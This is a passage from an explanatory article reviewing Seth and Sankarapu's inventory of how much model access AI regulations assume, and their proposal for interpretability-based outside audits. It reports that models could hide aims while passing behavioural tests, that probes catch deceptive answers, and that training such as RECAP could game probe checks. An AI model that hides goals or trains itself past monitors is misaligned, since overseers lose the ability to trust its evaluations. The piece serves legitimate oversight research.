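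They coded an instrument green if V was at least as high as A, amber if V was lower but special access arrangements could close the gap, and red if evaluators had no widely used way to close it. They based V on the access that groups such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute routinely received under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025.

| Code | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
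| Green | 0 | |
| Green and amber | 1 | Singapore's AI Verify |
| Amber | 16 | The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk; South Korea's AI Basic Act |
| Red | 3 | The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems; SB 53; the vetoed SB 1047 |
| Not coded | 1 | A UN resolution |

Singapore did best because its testing toolkit covers only properties that outsiders can measure from a model's behaviour, such as bias and robustness. Outsiders cannot confirm from behaviour that a model has no hidden aims, because a model with hidden aims could behave as if it had none in every test.

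But the colours don't follow the stated rule. Eight of the amber instruments are listed as assuming only black-box access, which evaluators already have, so by the rule they should be green. SB 53 is red although it is listed as needing only black-box access and documentation. Seth and Sankarapu seem instead to have chosen the colours by whether anyone could verify the most ambitious claims each instrument deals with. That is a reasonable test, but the result depends on how they read those claims. They also checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original legal texts. In their discussion they count four red entries, apparently because they include SB 1047 twice.

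They acknowledge that the coding is partly a matter of judgment, and that many of these instruments may be designed to make companies follow a process, such as documenting risks and reporting incidents, but not prove the outcome. Both work for a company, Lexsi Labs, and nobody independent has yet repeated the coding.

The inventory also predates the Commission's implementing regulation. The Commission can now demand access that the voluntary agreements did not offer, so the gap for general-purpose models in the EU is smaller than the amber code indicates, at least for the Commission.

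### Adding interpretability to outside evaluations

Seth and Sankarapu propose that AI companies let outside evaluators check evidence from inside the model. The company would first make a precise claim, for example that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. It would support the claim with its usual refusal statistics and three further kinds of evidence:

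- A linear probe that predicts from the activations whether a prompt asks for such help. It must achieve an AUC of at least 0.95 on examples it has not seen.
- An activation-patching experiment that identifies components the refusals depend on. Disabling them must reduce the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training, to show that the mechanism appeared during that training.

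An evaluator would repeat all three analyses on secure hardware to keep the weights secret, and would publish the outcome even if the results did not hold up. The evaluator or an independent body would set the minimum thresholds beforehand, and the company and the evaluator could agree to raise them but not lower them. The computing budget would also be fixed in advance, perhaps at one day on a single high-end Nvidia chip.

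Seth and Sankarapu estimate that probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible on secure hardware for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Full patching of models with more than 405 billion parameters is not yet practical on that hardware. The comparison also requires the version of the model from before safety training, which companies may be reluctant to share.

Many researchers doubt that these methods are reliable enough for regulators to use. Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes or even random baselines, and they note that Google DeepMind has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. For this reason, they propose a voluntary trial rather than a legal requirement. To support the trial, they cite an experiment in which teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. The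 teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the model's data.

Probes have done well at detecting deception. In one study, they detected 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. Even this error rate could be a problem in ordinary use, because if one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, a probe would flag about ten honest answers for every deceptive one.

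Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection is that regulators might replace weak behavioural evidence with weak evidence from inside the model. A probe can give the same result every time and still read information that the model does not use. A company could also train its model to pass the tests. Dingeto's RECAP method, for example, makes chosen content easy for a probe to read, and increasingly so during training, so it could pass two of the three tests. But patching that content barely changed the model's behaviour, so the remaining test would probably have exposed the problem.

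The three tests together therefore offer more protection than any one alone. But the evaluator would run the company's own code, and a company that had tried many probes and patching experiments could submit only the ones that worked. Seth and Sankarapu want governments to narrow the claims they ask companies to prove if a trial shows that evaluators cannot reliably reproduce such evidence.
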